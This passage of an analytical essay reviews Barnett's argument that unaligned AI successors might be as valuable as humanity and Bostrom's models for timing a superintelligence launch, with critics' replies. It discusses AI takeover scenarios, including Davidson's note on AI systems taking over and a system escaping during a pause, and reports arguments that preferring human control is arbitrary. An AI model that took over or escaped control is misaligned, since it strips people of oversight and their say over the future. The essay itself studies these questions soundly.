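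The octopus is weaker evidence than it looks, because octopuses and humans both evolved and both have nervous systems. A commenter pointed out that some people regard intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and consciousness and joy as separate features of the human mind. On that view, developers could build an extremely capable system that isn't conscious and feels no joy.

Another answer is that welfare doesn't require experience. Some respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, thought that welfare and moral standing depend on something like real goals or desires. This view makes Barnett's argument easier to make, since advanced AI systems will very likely pursue goals in some sense. But a thermostat also pursues a goal in some sense, and switching it off doesn't wrong it. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain which kinds of goals count,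 and AI systems might or might not have goals of those kinds.

Doubt about whether AI successors would be conscious can be enough to justify caution. If they have a 70 percent chance of being conscious, and conscious successors would match humans exactly, v is 0.7 and the pause gains three million years. Barnett replies that AI systems might have richer experiences than humans, which would raise v. That is possible, but the richer experiences would have to offset the doubt almost completely to defeat the case for caution.

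### What the successors would do with the universe

Conscious successors could still produce little welfare. Barnett quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who thinks an automated PepsiCo spreading through space is as realistic as a civilisation of machine artists. Barnett answers that developers train AI systems largely on human writing, so even unaligned systems will probably absorb human ideas about what matters. He also thinks humans set a low standard, because few are total utilitarians, most want comfort and wealth for themselves and their families, and they often breed other conscious creatures for food.

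Several commenters thought this missed the main source of value. Someone who deliberately designs good lives could get far more welfare from the same computing power than an economy would produce as a by-product. The comparison would then depend on how much of each civilisation's resources goes to people or AI systems with that aim, even if they are a small minority. Barnett responded that selfish happiness counts as much as happiness created for altruistic reasons. That is true on the total view, but one commenter noted that selfish beings have little reason to create more beings, so ten billion people using a galaxy for their own enjoyment would produce far less welfare than it could support.

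Another commenter used a simple model to argue for human control. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values that fit human moral concepts, and utilitarianism is one of them. Humanity holds 1,000 of these, including utilitarianism, and gives each equal weight. Aligned AI would give utilitarianism a weight of 1/1,000. Unaligned AI would draw its values at random from the million, so its expected weight on utilitarianism would be 1/1,000,000. If only resources devoted to utilitarian aims produced welfare, v would be 0.001.

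This argument depends mostly on the assumption of a random draw, and Barnett's point about human training data is a reason to reject that assumption. Training on human writing could raise v a great deal, but the case for caution would disappear only if it made AI values almost as favourable to welfare as human values. Barnett also asked why the same worry doesn't apply to future generations of humans, since utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. The commenter worried about this too, but less, because future humans will share much more of their background with people today than unaligned AI systems will.

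The systems that take over may also be unusually bad. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note for Forethought, Davidson (2025) says that current AI systems are nicer and more honest than most humans, and expects future ones to have values humans would recognise. But a successful takeover would be evidence that training had failed. Davidson separates training an AI system to accept human control from training it to have good values. The first could fail completely while the second partly succeeded. He therefore thinks that AI systems that took over might waste large parts of the future and still create a lot of value by human standards. That would put v well above 0 but well short of 1, a range in which the pause is worth millions of years.

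### Waiting to learn more

One commenter defended alignment, and possibly a pause, even if v might be 1 on average, because humans can't reverse an AI takeover. If they stay in control and later discover that unaligned AI systems would make excellent successors, they can still hand over the future.

Suppose v is equally likely to be 0 or 2. Its expected value is 1, so replacement looks neutral. But if humans could find out v before deciding, they would keep control if it was 0 and hand over if it was 2. The expected value would then be (1 + 2)/2, or 1.5.

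Barnett objects that this gives special weight to human judgement, and that humans may have poor values. If humans would refuse to hand over even to much better successors, being able to choose is worth nothing. But if there is even a 1 percent chance that they would discover the truth and act on it, keeping control is worth 1.005 instead of 1. For a billion-year future, reducing the risk of replacement by one percentage point is then worth 50,000 years, compared with the one year lost to the pause.

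This calculation assumes that humans don't hand over to bad successors by mistake and that the pause does no lasting harm. Barnett especially doubts the second assumption, because of the powers governments might need to enforce a pause. He also points out that developers could use the extra time to make AI systems more obedient to existing institutions without making them morally better. He concedes that a short period of careful work on AI design might help if it had no other downsides. Davidson suggests that developers could use such a period to train coding systems in simulated companies, with colleagues and customers, and assess how the systems treat people as well as whether they finish the task.

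### The people alive now

The other side of Barnett's dilemma is that people die during the delay. In an exchange with a critic, he imagined a ten-year pause that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. If 68 million people die each year and advanced AI would have saved them, the pause leads to 680 million deaths, or about 8.3 percent of the world's population, while the lower risk saves only 1 percent in expectation.

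Launching sooner is clearly better here because the risk falls by only a tenth of a percentage point a year. Roughly 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year, so on a simple count of deaths, a pause benefits living people if it lowers the risk by more than 0.8 percentage points a year. The one-year pause that lowers the risk from 10 to 9 percent saves about 80 million lives in expectation and loses at most about 68 million. These figures are close enough that the result depends on further assumptions, and the lifespans Bostrom assumes favour launching. Concern for living people is therefore a reason to oppose pauses that lower the risk slowly, but a much weaker reason to oppose a pause in which safety work goes well.

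Barnett considers the objection that radical life extension is too speculative to justify a risk of extinction. He replies that extinction is speculative too, because both outcomes require extremely powerful AI. A commenter countered that a fairly limited AI system inside a nuclear command system might kill billions of people while being nowhere near able to cure ageing.

Barnett also compares the risk to driving, which most people accept even though the lifetime chance of dying in a car is above 1 percent. But drivers mostly choose that risk for themselves, while a developer who launches advanced AI chooses it for everyone.

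### Partiality to humanity

Some people simply want humanity to continue. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett objects that this view implies it would be justified to delay a cure for ageing by 100 years, and let billions of people die early, to cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. He calls the view speciesist, and in *A reflection on the posts I have written* he says the priority on preserving humanity probably comes from a bias in favour of humans. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* he describes the preference for human over AI values as "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an impartial standpoint. He argues that every generation already dies and leaves the world to successors with different values.

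In a LessWrong discussion, *There are two moral worldviews*, one participant defended partiality by comparing wanting humanity to survive with loving one's own family more than other families. Nobody expects strangers to share that love, but most people think it is permissible. Another participant replied that inborn preferences need further justification, because humans also have an inborn urge to hurt their opponents and do well to suppress it. The answer was that a person can keep a preference for humanity without giving up other goals, although this might not be true if sentient AI systems needed the same resources.

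Partiality also comes in degrees. If someone gives AI welfare 90 percent of the weight of human welfare, a civilisation with v = 1 counts as 0.9, and the pause is worth a million years. A mild preference for humans is therefore enough to justify the pause when the two civilisations are about equally good, but not if AI successors would produce a hundred times as much welfare. Opposing replacement would then require either a very strong preference for humans or a different kind of moral objection.

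One such objection is that a takeover would kill or disempower billions of people who never agreed to it. This is a reason to oppose forced replacement whatever the value of v, and it doesn't depend on humans being a special species. Nor does it rule out voluntary change. One participant in the LessWrong discussion could accept a future in which people gradually altered their bodies and minds until they were no longer human in the usual sense. Another suggested dividing space, giving everything within a billion light years to those who want a recognisably human future and the rest to those who want to maximise value. Humans could negotiate such a division only if they still had enough power to bargain, which is a reason not to launch a system likely to take that power from them.

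## Bostrom's 2026 argument: should people alive today accept the risk?

Barnett argued for developing AI quickly by counting the people who die during a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts the years of life they lose and asks how much risk is worth taking to gain them. He doesn't define superintelligence precisely, but he expects it to cure diseases and reverse ageing if the launch goes well.

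### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, it will bring many more years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on things like the patient's tolerance for risk and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. In the AI case, progress in safety research corresponds to the arrival of the better surgeon.

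Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since ageing and disease will kill everyone now alive. But those deaths would happen one at a time and people's children would outlive them, whereas a failed AI launch would leave no survivors. Someone who counts only the remaining years of living people can ignore this difference, but most objections to the paper are based on it.

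### The 97 percent threshold

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He puts average remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He then supposes that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

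Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

The general version uses four more quantities. The annual risk of death is m₀ without superintelligence and m₁ after a successful launch. At a constant annual risk m, a person can expect to live another 1/m years. The weights q₀ and q₁, both positive, represent how good a year of life is before and after the launch. Never launching is then worth q₀/m₀, and launching is worth (1 − x)q₁/m₁, so launching is better if

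x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

Bostrom gives these thresholds for different assumptions about how much longer and better life would become:

| Remaining years after a successful launch | Life equally good | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life at the same quality, the threshold falls to 33 percent. If people live 400 years instead of 1,400, it is still 90 percent. The threshold therefore depends heavily on whether superintelligence defeats ageing, but much less on how long people live if it does. When a commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that the 1,400-year figure looked arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that it somewhat was, and said he had picked it to show that life expectancy could rise even at high levels of risk.

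The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, average remaining life after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77 percent. But the other nine would be accepting a 77 percent risk of death for no extra years. A commenter on Bostrom's LessWrong post imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would benefit. That would raise average remaining life by about four and a half hours and put the threshold at roughly one in 80,000.

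### What the model leaves out

The model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. Bostrom told another commenter that it was not meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model also compares launching with never launching, which is a weak alternative. A patient may be right to prefer a dangerous operation to no operation, but wrong to have it today if a better surgeon arrives next month. Bostrom's later models, which let the risk fall over time, address when to launch.

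Bostrom also sets aside the impersonal view, along with considerations he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and a policy that changes the date will have other effects. He does offer a slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly and then perhaps pausing briefly before deploying it.

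### Who gains from an earlier launch

People who are old or ill are more likely to die while they wait. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, both groups should want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and comfortable.

The one-year pause shows how far their interests diverge. Launching now, at a 10 percent risk, gives each person 0.90 × 1,400, or 1,260 expected years. If h is a person's chance of dying during the pause, waiting for the risk to fall to 9 percent gives roughly

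(1 − h) × 0.91 × 1,400 + 1,

where the extra 1 is the year of waiting. The two options are equally good when h is about 1.2 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, with an h of about 0.07 percent, gains about 14 expected years from the pause. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying that year loses about 112.

For the population as a whole, the answer depends on how many people die each year. Bostrom's models convert 40 remaining years of life into a constant annual risk of death of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, which makes launching now better than this pause. But at the death toll Bostrom cites, only about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year. The constant risk is too high for the near future because most people's deaths are decades away. At 0.75 percent, the pause is better for living people by an average of about five years each.

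### Priority to the worst off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because the people with the most to gain from speed are mostly badly off already. He says that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, although the gap is narrower because their populations are younger.

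Age is harder to handle, because it's unclear whether an old person or a young one is worse off. If people with fewer years left are worse off, the old get extra weight, which favours speed. Measuring by years lived so far instead gives the young extra weight, which favours waiting. Bostrom rejects this second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a condition that will kill them at 30, and there is one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it just because he has lived less.

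Bostrom thinks total lifespan is a more plausible measure, and it gives the two patients equal claims. If life expectancy keeps rising as it has recently, the people in rich countries with the shortest total lifespans will be those now aged about 80. Younger people will benefit from more decades of medical progress, while centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. This measure therefore also favours speed in rich countries. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the result less clear, and Bostrom doesn't claim to know it.

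### The full cup

Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but that living much longer adds little because a person has already had a full life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would make the best launch date significantly later, since most of the 1,400 years would add little value. The young would also count as worse off than the old, because they might not reach 70 and certainly wouldn't if the launch failed.

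The effect can be very large. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before turning 70. If years after 70 count for nothing and life gets no better, a launch that would guarantee all 40 years if it succeeded is worthwhile only if the risk of failure is below 7.5 percent. If success also made life twice as good, the threshold would be 54 percent, so a full-cup view can still support a risky launch for the sake of better lives.

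Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. Successful superintelligence would restore people's health, and their friends and families would live on too. He also cites a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or older how much time they would give up in exchange for excellent health. Over two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year. The study is good evidence that many old people value the life they have, even when they are ill, but it is much weaker evidence of the value of a nine-hundredth year. The 97 percent threshold depends on counting such years in full.

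### One patient's position

A LessWrong commenter said the paper took the point of view of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". Another defended Bostrom, pointing out that he discusses differences between age groups and models what would happen if death rates fell before the launch.

Age makes little difference in the go/no-go model, where even someone with 60 years left to live has a threshold of 96 percent. The criticism is much stronger when the choice is between launching now and launching later, because most young people would gain from the one-year pause and many old people would lose.

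The first commenter also complained that Bostrom never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will defeat ageing without superintelligence. If living people had an even chance of getting the same 1,400 years that way, their life expectancy without superintelligence would be 720 years and the threshold would fall to 49 percent. With a 10 percent chance, the threshold would be 87 percent. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but said it had been slow so far. He hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason for any pause to come late.

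Other commenters objected that death is the worst outcome in the model, when a failed launch might leave people alive in permanent servitude. If half of all failures gave people 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good, the threshold would drop from 97 to 65 percent.

### A certain death for 97 percent

In a footnote, Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One commenter applied this to a hypothetical launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent 1,400 years each. In a world of eight billion, the 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years of life between them, compared with 320 billion for everyone if nobody launched. Under the model, this launch scores the same as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone, and both score higher than never launching.

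Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. The commenter argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is even worse, because the 3 percent of humanity who survived the killing could rebuild, while extinction would leave nobody to do so.

Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technological progress continue, even if their consequences are equivalent. Killing 97 percent would also make the lives of survivors and victims extremely unequal, which some egalitarians would object to even if everyone had faced the same odds.

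These replies explain why someone might judge the two cases differently, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out. The first reply also doesn't fit a developer well, because someone who launches a system knowing that it has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting progress continue.

### Children and the survival of humanity

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as years of good life for themselves. Bostrom had suggested in the paper that the effects of concern for relatives might roughly cancel out, because grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren might want an earlier one for their grandparents. He agreed that people also care about the world not ending, but said this belonged in the analysis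 of existential risk that he had set aside.

Another commenter showed how much difference that omission can make by rerunning Bostrom's timing model for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people would wait about eight months, launch at a risk of about 19 percent, and expect to live another 1,120 years. People willing to make the sacrifice would wait 11 years, launch at a risk of about 6 percent, and expect to live another 1,008 years. The 10 percent is the commenter's assumption, not a measurement of how much people care about future generations.

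Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, objected more harshly, comparing the person-affecting stance to that of someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't mind killing other people to do so. He called this attitude "deeply sociopathic". He also said that, by the same analysis, earlier generations should have bet everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Under the go/no-go model, they should have refused any bet with less than a 2.9 percent chance of success if 1,400 years were at stake, but accepted odds of one in 20,000 if a million years were at stake. Bostrom's later models reduce this problem by giving extra years less value as lives get longer.

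Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they cared only about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend far more on services for people today than on storing nuclear waste safely, and they leave debts for later generations to pay. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it directly.

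Habryka is right about the distinction. The evidence on both sides is consistent with the public caring somewhat about humanity's future, and the rerun suggests that this much concern is enough to change the answer.

But Habryka's comparison is too harsh on person-affecting views in general. In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Elliott reports that a growing number of philosophers accept the narrow versions' implication in the Non-Identity Problem that creating the worse-off person is permissible. Others have developed wider versions that avoid this implication. Elliott still thinks person-affecting views face a serious dilemma, and none of this makes it more plausible that only people alive now matter.

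### Consent and how people might use the paper

The surgery analogy has the same weakness as Barnett's comparison to driving, because patients choose their own risk and most people exposed to a launch would not. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should need the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, which he doubts they would get. He expects most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, and would not answer 95 percent or even 1 percent.

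Häggström considers the possible reply that people are confused about what they want and would agree with Bostrom's analysis if they thought clearly. He calls this paternalism and rejects it when pursuing a longer life means accepting a 95 percent chance that everyone dies.

Kulveit had made a similar point on LessWrong, and Bostrom replied that analysing a patient's options doesn't take the decision away from the patient. Likewise, one can study how a launch would affect people's interests without saying who should decide. That is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but an average across people can't replace their consent when a one-year delay would add 14 years to a healthy 20-year-old's life expectancy and take more than a century off a very ill person's.

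Häggström also objects to Bostrom's statement that he is considering only existing people. He calls it a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still publishing the case for them, and he worries that policymakers will take the paper's calculations literally. Kulveit similarly expected people to quote the paper to support speeding up AI, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

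On LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated moral view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which rival moral theories bargain over what to do. He therefore considers it worth working out what the person-affecting view implies by itself, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view.

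Bostrom states the restriction in the paper's subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, which answers much of the charge of deniability. But it doesn't excuse how he presents the surgery analogy. As Habryka pointed out, Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate comparison without adding that this is true only on a person-affecting view. For anyone who also cares about the people who would have come later, the comparison would fit only if the patient's death also ended the family line.

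## Bostrom's 2026 timing model: how long to wait and what discounting does

The 97 percent threshold comes from comparing launching superintelligence now with never launching it. A third option is to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Bostrom built his timing model to find the wait that would give people alive today the longest lives on average.

### The best launch date

Before the launch, everyone in the model has the same annual risk of death, m₀ = 1/40, which gives an average of 40 years of remaining life. After a successful launch, the risk drops to m₁ = 1/1,400. A launch today would kill everyone with probability p₀. Safety work removes a fixed share g of the remaining launch risk each year. If g is 10 percent, a 20 percent risk falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two. In continuous time, the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g).

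If the launch happens at time t, people can expect to live another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term is the time they live while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best launch date:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today.

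If the starting risk is 20 percent and safety progress is 10 percent a year, r is about 0.105. The bracket is then 0.2 × 0.1304/0.0243, or 1.074. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by r gives a wait of 0.67 years, or 8.1 months. By then the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent.

That final risk doesn't depend on the starting risk. With 10 percent progress a year, people should launch once the risk reaches 18.6 percent. That takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and 15.9 years if it starts at 99 percent. A commenter on Bostrom's LessWrong post worried that anyone who reran the model each year for the people then alive would postpone the launch forever. This doesn't happen as long as safety work keeps lowering the risk, because each rerun starts from a lower risk and gives a shorter wait.

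The best waits for a range of cases are:

| Yearly safety progress | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
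| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The LessWrong version gives 14.3 years for a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress. The figure here is 31.4, which follows from the formula and matches the result of a commenter who coded the model. The 14.3 is probably a copying mistake, since it is the correct figure for the neighbouring 80 percent case.

Waits are short when safety work is very fast, because it is soon finished, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Häggström points out that in some cases people should launch immediately even at a risk of 95 percent. In the basic model, this is true only if safety work removes less than about 0.06 percent of the risk a year. If it removes 0.1 percent a year, the best wait from a 95 percent risk is 16.9 years.

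### Discounting and better lives

Pure time preference at a rate ρ changes only the m₀ + r term in the formula, which becomes m₀ + ρ + r. When ρ is 3 percent a year, the wait in the 20 percent case grows from 8.1 months to 2.6 years, and people launch at a risk of 15.1 percent.

Discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the extra years that superintelligence could bring. At a 3 percent discount rate, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people have without superintelligence are worth about 18. Success therefore multiplies the value of a person's remaining life by less than two, instead of by 35. If safety work made no progress, launching would be better than never launching only if the risk were below about 44 percent. The 97 percent threshold assumes that people value a year in the distant future as much as the coming one.

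With discounting, the best wait can still be very long, such as 825 years when the starting risk is 99 percent and safety progress is 0.1 percent a year. Hardly anyone alive today would live to see that launch, so in a model that counts only existing people, waiting that long is effectively the same as never launching.

Bostrom then supposes that superintelligence also makes each year of life better, raising its quality weight from q₀ to q₁. If life becomes twice as good and the discount rate stays at 3 percent, people should launch at any risk below 24.7 percent, so the 2.6-year wait disappears.

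| Discount rate | Quality of life after launch | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same | 18.6% | 8.1 months |
| 3% | Same | 15.1% | 2.6 years |
| 0 | Twice as good | 18.9% | 6.4 months |
| 3% | Twice as good | 24.7% | None |

A better future can justify only so much haste, because it also increases what people lose if the launch kills them. With these rates of discounting and safety progress, nobody should launch at a risk above about 34 percent, even if life afterwards would be ten thousand times better.

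The length of life after success also has a limited effect on timing. With no discounting and a starting risk of 20 percent, replacing Bostrom's 1,400 years with an endless life shortens the wait only from 8.1 months to 4.8. This counts against a commenter's complaint that assuming a billion years would make the model favour an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. Once someone has decided that superintelligence is worth having, the launch date depends mainly on how fast safety work reduces the risk compared with how fast people die of ordinary causes.

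### How much safety a year of waiting must buy

The formula for the launch date requires a forecast of safety progress over many years. Someone deciding whether to pause now needs a simpler number, the break-even risk reduction: the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe that would make a one-year delay worthwhile. Bostrom doesn't state this number, but it follows from his model.

Let C be the value of a successful launch, which is q₁/(m₁ + ρ). If the current risk is p, launching now is worth (1 − p)C. Waiting a short time has three effects, which at an annual rate are:

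- People gain q₀ from living through the wait.
- They lose (m₀ + ρ)(1 − p)C, because some die first and the rest discount a later launch.
- They gain C times the fall in risk.

Dividing everything by C shows that waiting pays while the risk falls each year by more than

(m₀ + ρ)(1 − p) − (m₁ + ρ)(q₀/q₁).

With no discounting, equal quality of life and a risk of 10 percent, the break-even reduction is 0.025 × 0.9 − 0.0007, or about 2.2 percentage points. A one-year pause would have to lower the risk from 10 percent to about 7.8 percent, so the pause that lowers it to 9 percent does not break even. With a 3 percent discount rate, the break-even reduction is 1.9 points, and if life also becomes twice as good, it is 3.4 points.

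In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder derived a condition of much the same form by weighing the one-off risk of launching AGI against the background risk that builds up while humanity waits. According to Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. If the aim is for humanity to survive, waiting improves the odds as long as the launch risk, p, falls by more than h(1 − p) a year, where h is the annual chance of extinction from other causes.

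The difference arises because an individual is far more likely to die during the wait than a species is to go extinct. If h is 0.1 percent, the break-even reduction at a 10 percent risk is 0.09 percentage points, about a twenty-fourth of the figure for people alive today. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about 29 years and launch at a risk just under 1 percent, while someone who counted only the lifespans of living people would wait eight months.

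Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noted that selfish actors should accept larger risks, so sharing safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. For example, a technique could make a launch just safe enough for a selfish developer who would otherwise have waited.

### When impatience speeds up the launch

Discounting lengthened the wait when life after the launch was no better than before, and removed it when life became twice as good. Bostrom notes this reversal without giving the point at which it happens. His formulas imply that discounting brings the launch forward once

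q₁/q₀ > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r.

With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the turning point is a ratio of about 1.23. At exactly that ratio, people should launch when the risk is 18.7 percent, whatever their discount rate.

Discounting can favour either delay or hurry because a launch affects the near future as well as the distant one. It replaces a life of quality q₀ with a 1 − p chance of a life of quality q₁. If (1 − p)q₁ is less than q₀, the launch makes the next few years worse on average and pays off only through the extra centuries, which an impatient person cares less about. If (1 − p)q₁ is greater than q₀, even the next few years look better with a launch, so impatience favours hurrying. When life is no better after the launch, the first condition holds at any level of risk, so discounting always favours delay.

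Bostrom's results fit this derivation. In one case, life becomes twice as good, the starting risk is 50 percent and safety work removes 10 percent of the risk a year. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 3 to 5 percent then shortens the wait from 7.7 to 6.7 to 5.7 years. If safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, the turning point rises to 3.4, so a doubling of quality is no longer enough for a higher discount rate to shorten the wait. With a starting risk of 80 percent, the same three discount rates then give waits of 21.9, 27.1 and 31.4 years.

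On the total view, discounting weakens the case for a pause because it gives less weight to future generations. If only people now alive count, discounting can strengthen the case because it gives less weight to the distant years of their own lives. Whether a high discount rate favors a pause therefore depends on whose future is being discounted and how much better that future would be.

### Risk aversion over a lifetime

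Most people would refuse a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, though the average number of years is the same either way. Bostrom allows for this by giving extra years less value as a life gets longer. If x is the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years a person lives, its value is

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ).

A higher γ means more caution. Bostrom uses 0.26, a figure from health economics research on how people value length of life. At that level, doubling x makes a life about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want at least a 60 percent chance of success before risking everything to double x.

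With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after the launch, one standard formula for risk aversion turns an immediate launch into a wait of 1.1 years when the starting risk is 20 percent. When the starting risk is 50 percent, the wait grows from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is about 21 percent. Under a different standard formula, the launch is still immediate when the starting risk is 20 percent.

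The effect is modest partly because discounting has already reduced the gain. A successful launch is worth about 65 discounted, quality-adjusted years, compared with 18 without one, so γ applies to a gain of less than fourfold. A γ estimated from choices about ordinary lifespans also may not hold for lives lasting centuries. Representing someone who sees little value in a ninth century of life would require a γ above 0.26.

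### Pausing once the system exists

The model so far assumes that developers could launch today and that safety work always proceeds at the same pace. Bostrom's multiphase model drops both assumptions. In Phase 1 nobody can yet build AGI, and safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. Phase 2 begins when AGI is ready to deploy and lasts as long as developers choose to hold it back.

Bostrom expects a burst of progress at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can finally examine the real system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. He keeps the 3 percent discount rate, the doubled quality of life and the γ of 0.26.

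If AGI were available today with a risk of 20 percent, the first 3.6 months of a pause would lower the risk to about 14 percent and the following year would lower it to about 10.5 percent. The best pause would be 1.3 years. If AGI were ten years away and safety work removed 5 percent of the risk each year until then, the best pause would be only 3.6 months. The best pauses in Bostrom's model are often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because he assumed that safety progress would slow at those points. These results show that a pause should last as long as the fast progress does, but they are not forecasts of how long that will be.

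Bostrom also works out the best plan if people could shorten Phase 1. Suppose AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20 percent and Phase 1 progress is 5 percent a year. The best plan is then to skip Phase 1, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the original date. If the starting risk is 80 percent instead, the best plan is to use all five years and then pause for another 2.2.

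In Bostrom's model, five years of Phase 1 work at 5 percent a year removes about 23 percent of the risk, while the first 3.6 months with the finished system remove about 30 percent. He therefore advises reaching AGI quickly and slowing down just before deployment. If these figures are roughly right, a pause before AGI exists comes when each month of delay reduces risk the least.

But the model may understate the risks of hurrying. It assumes that the burst of safety progress in Phase 2 is equally large whether researchers have had 20 years to prepare or none. If they need those years to develop the methods they will use on the finished system, skipping them would make the burst smaller. The model also assumes that catastrophe can only happen at launch, so building and studying AGI carries no risk. In practice, someone could steal the system during the pause, or it could escape.

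Moving fast may also conflict in practice with pausing later. Developers mostly move faster when they are competing, and competition leaves the leader less time to pause. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a small number of months. A lead that short might let one company pause for 3.6 months, but a pause of 1.3 years would require rivals to stop too.

### Testing before launch

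Another of Bostrom's models separates making a system safer from finding out how safe it is. When AGI becomes available, nobody knows its true risk. It is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system whose risk is r at that moment fails the test with probability r. (This r is a level of risk, unlike the rate of progress earlier.)

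After each test result, the model uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each starting risk. Systems with a 5 percent risk pass 95 percent of the time and systems with a 95 percent risk pass 5 percent of the time, so one pass multiplies the odds that a system is the safer type by 19. A pass does much less to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, because those systems pass 90 and 80 percent of the time. Tests like these can therefore identify a terrible system, but they can't certify that a system is good.

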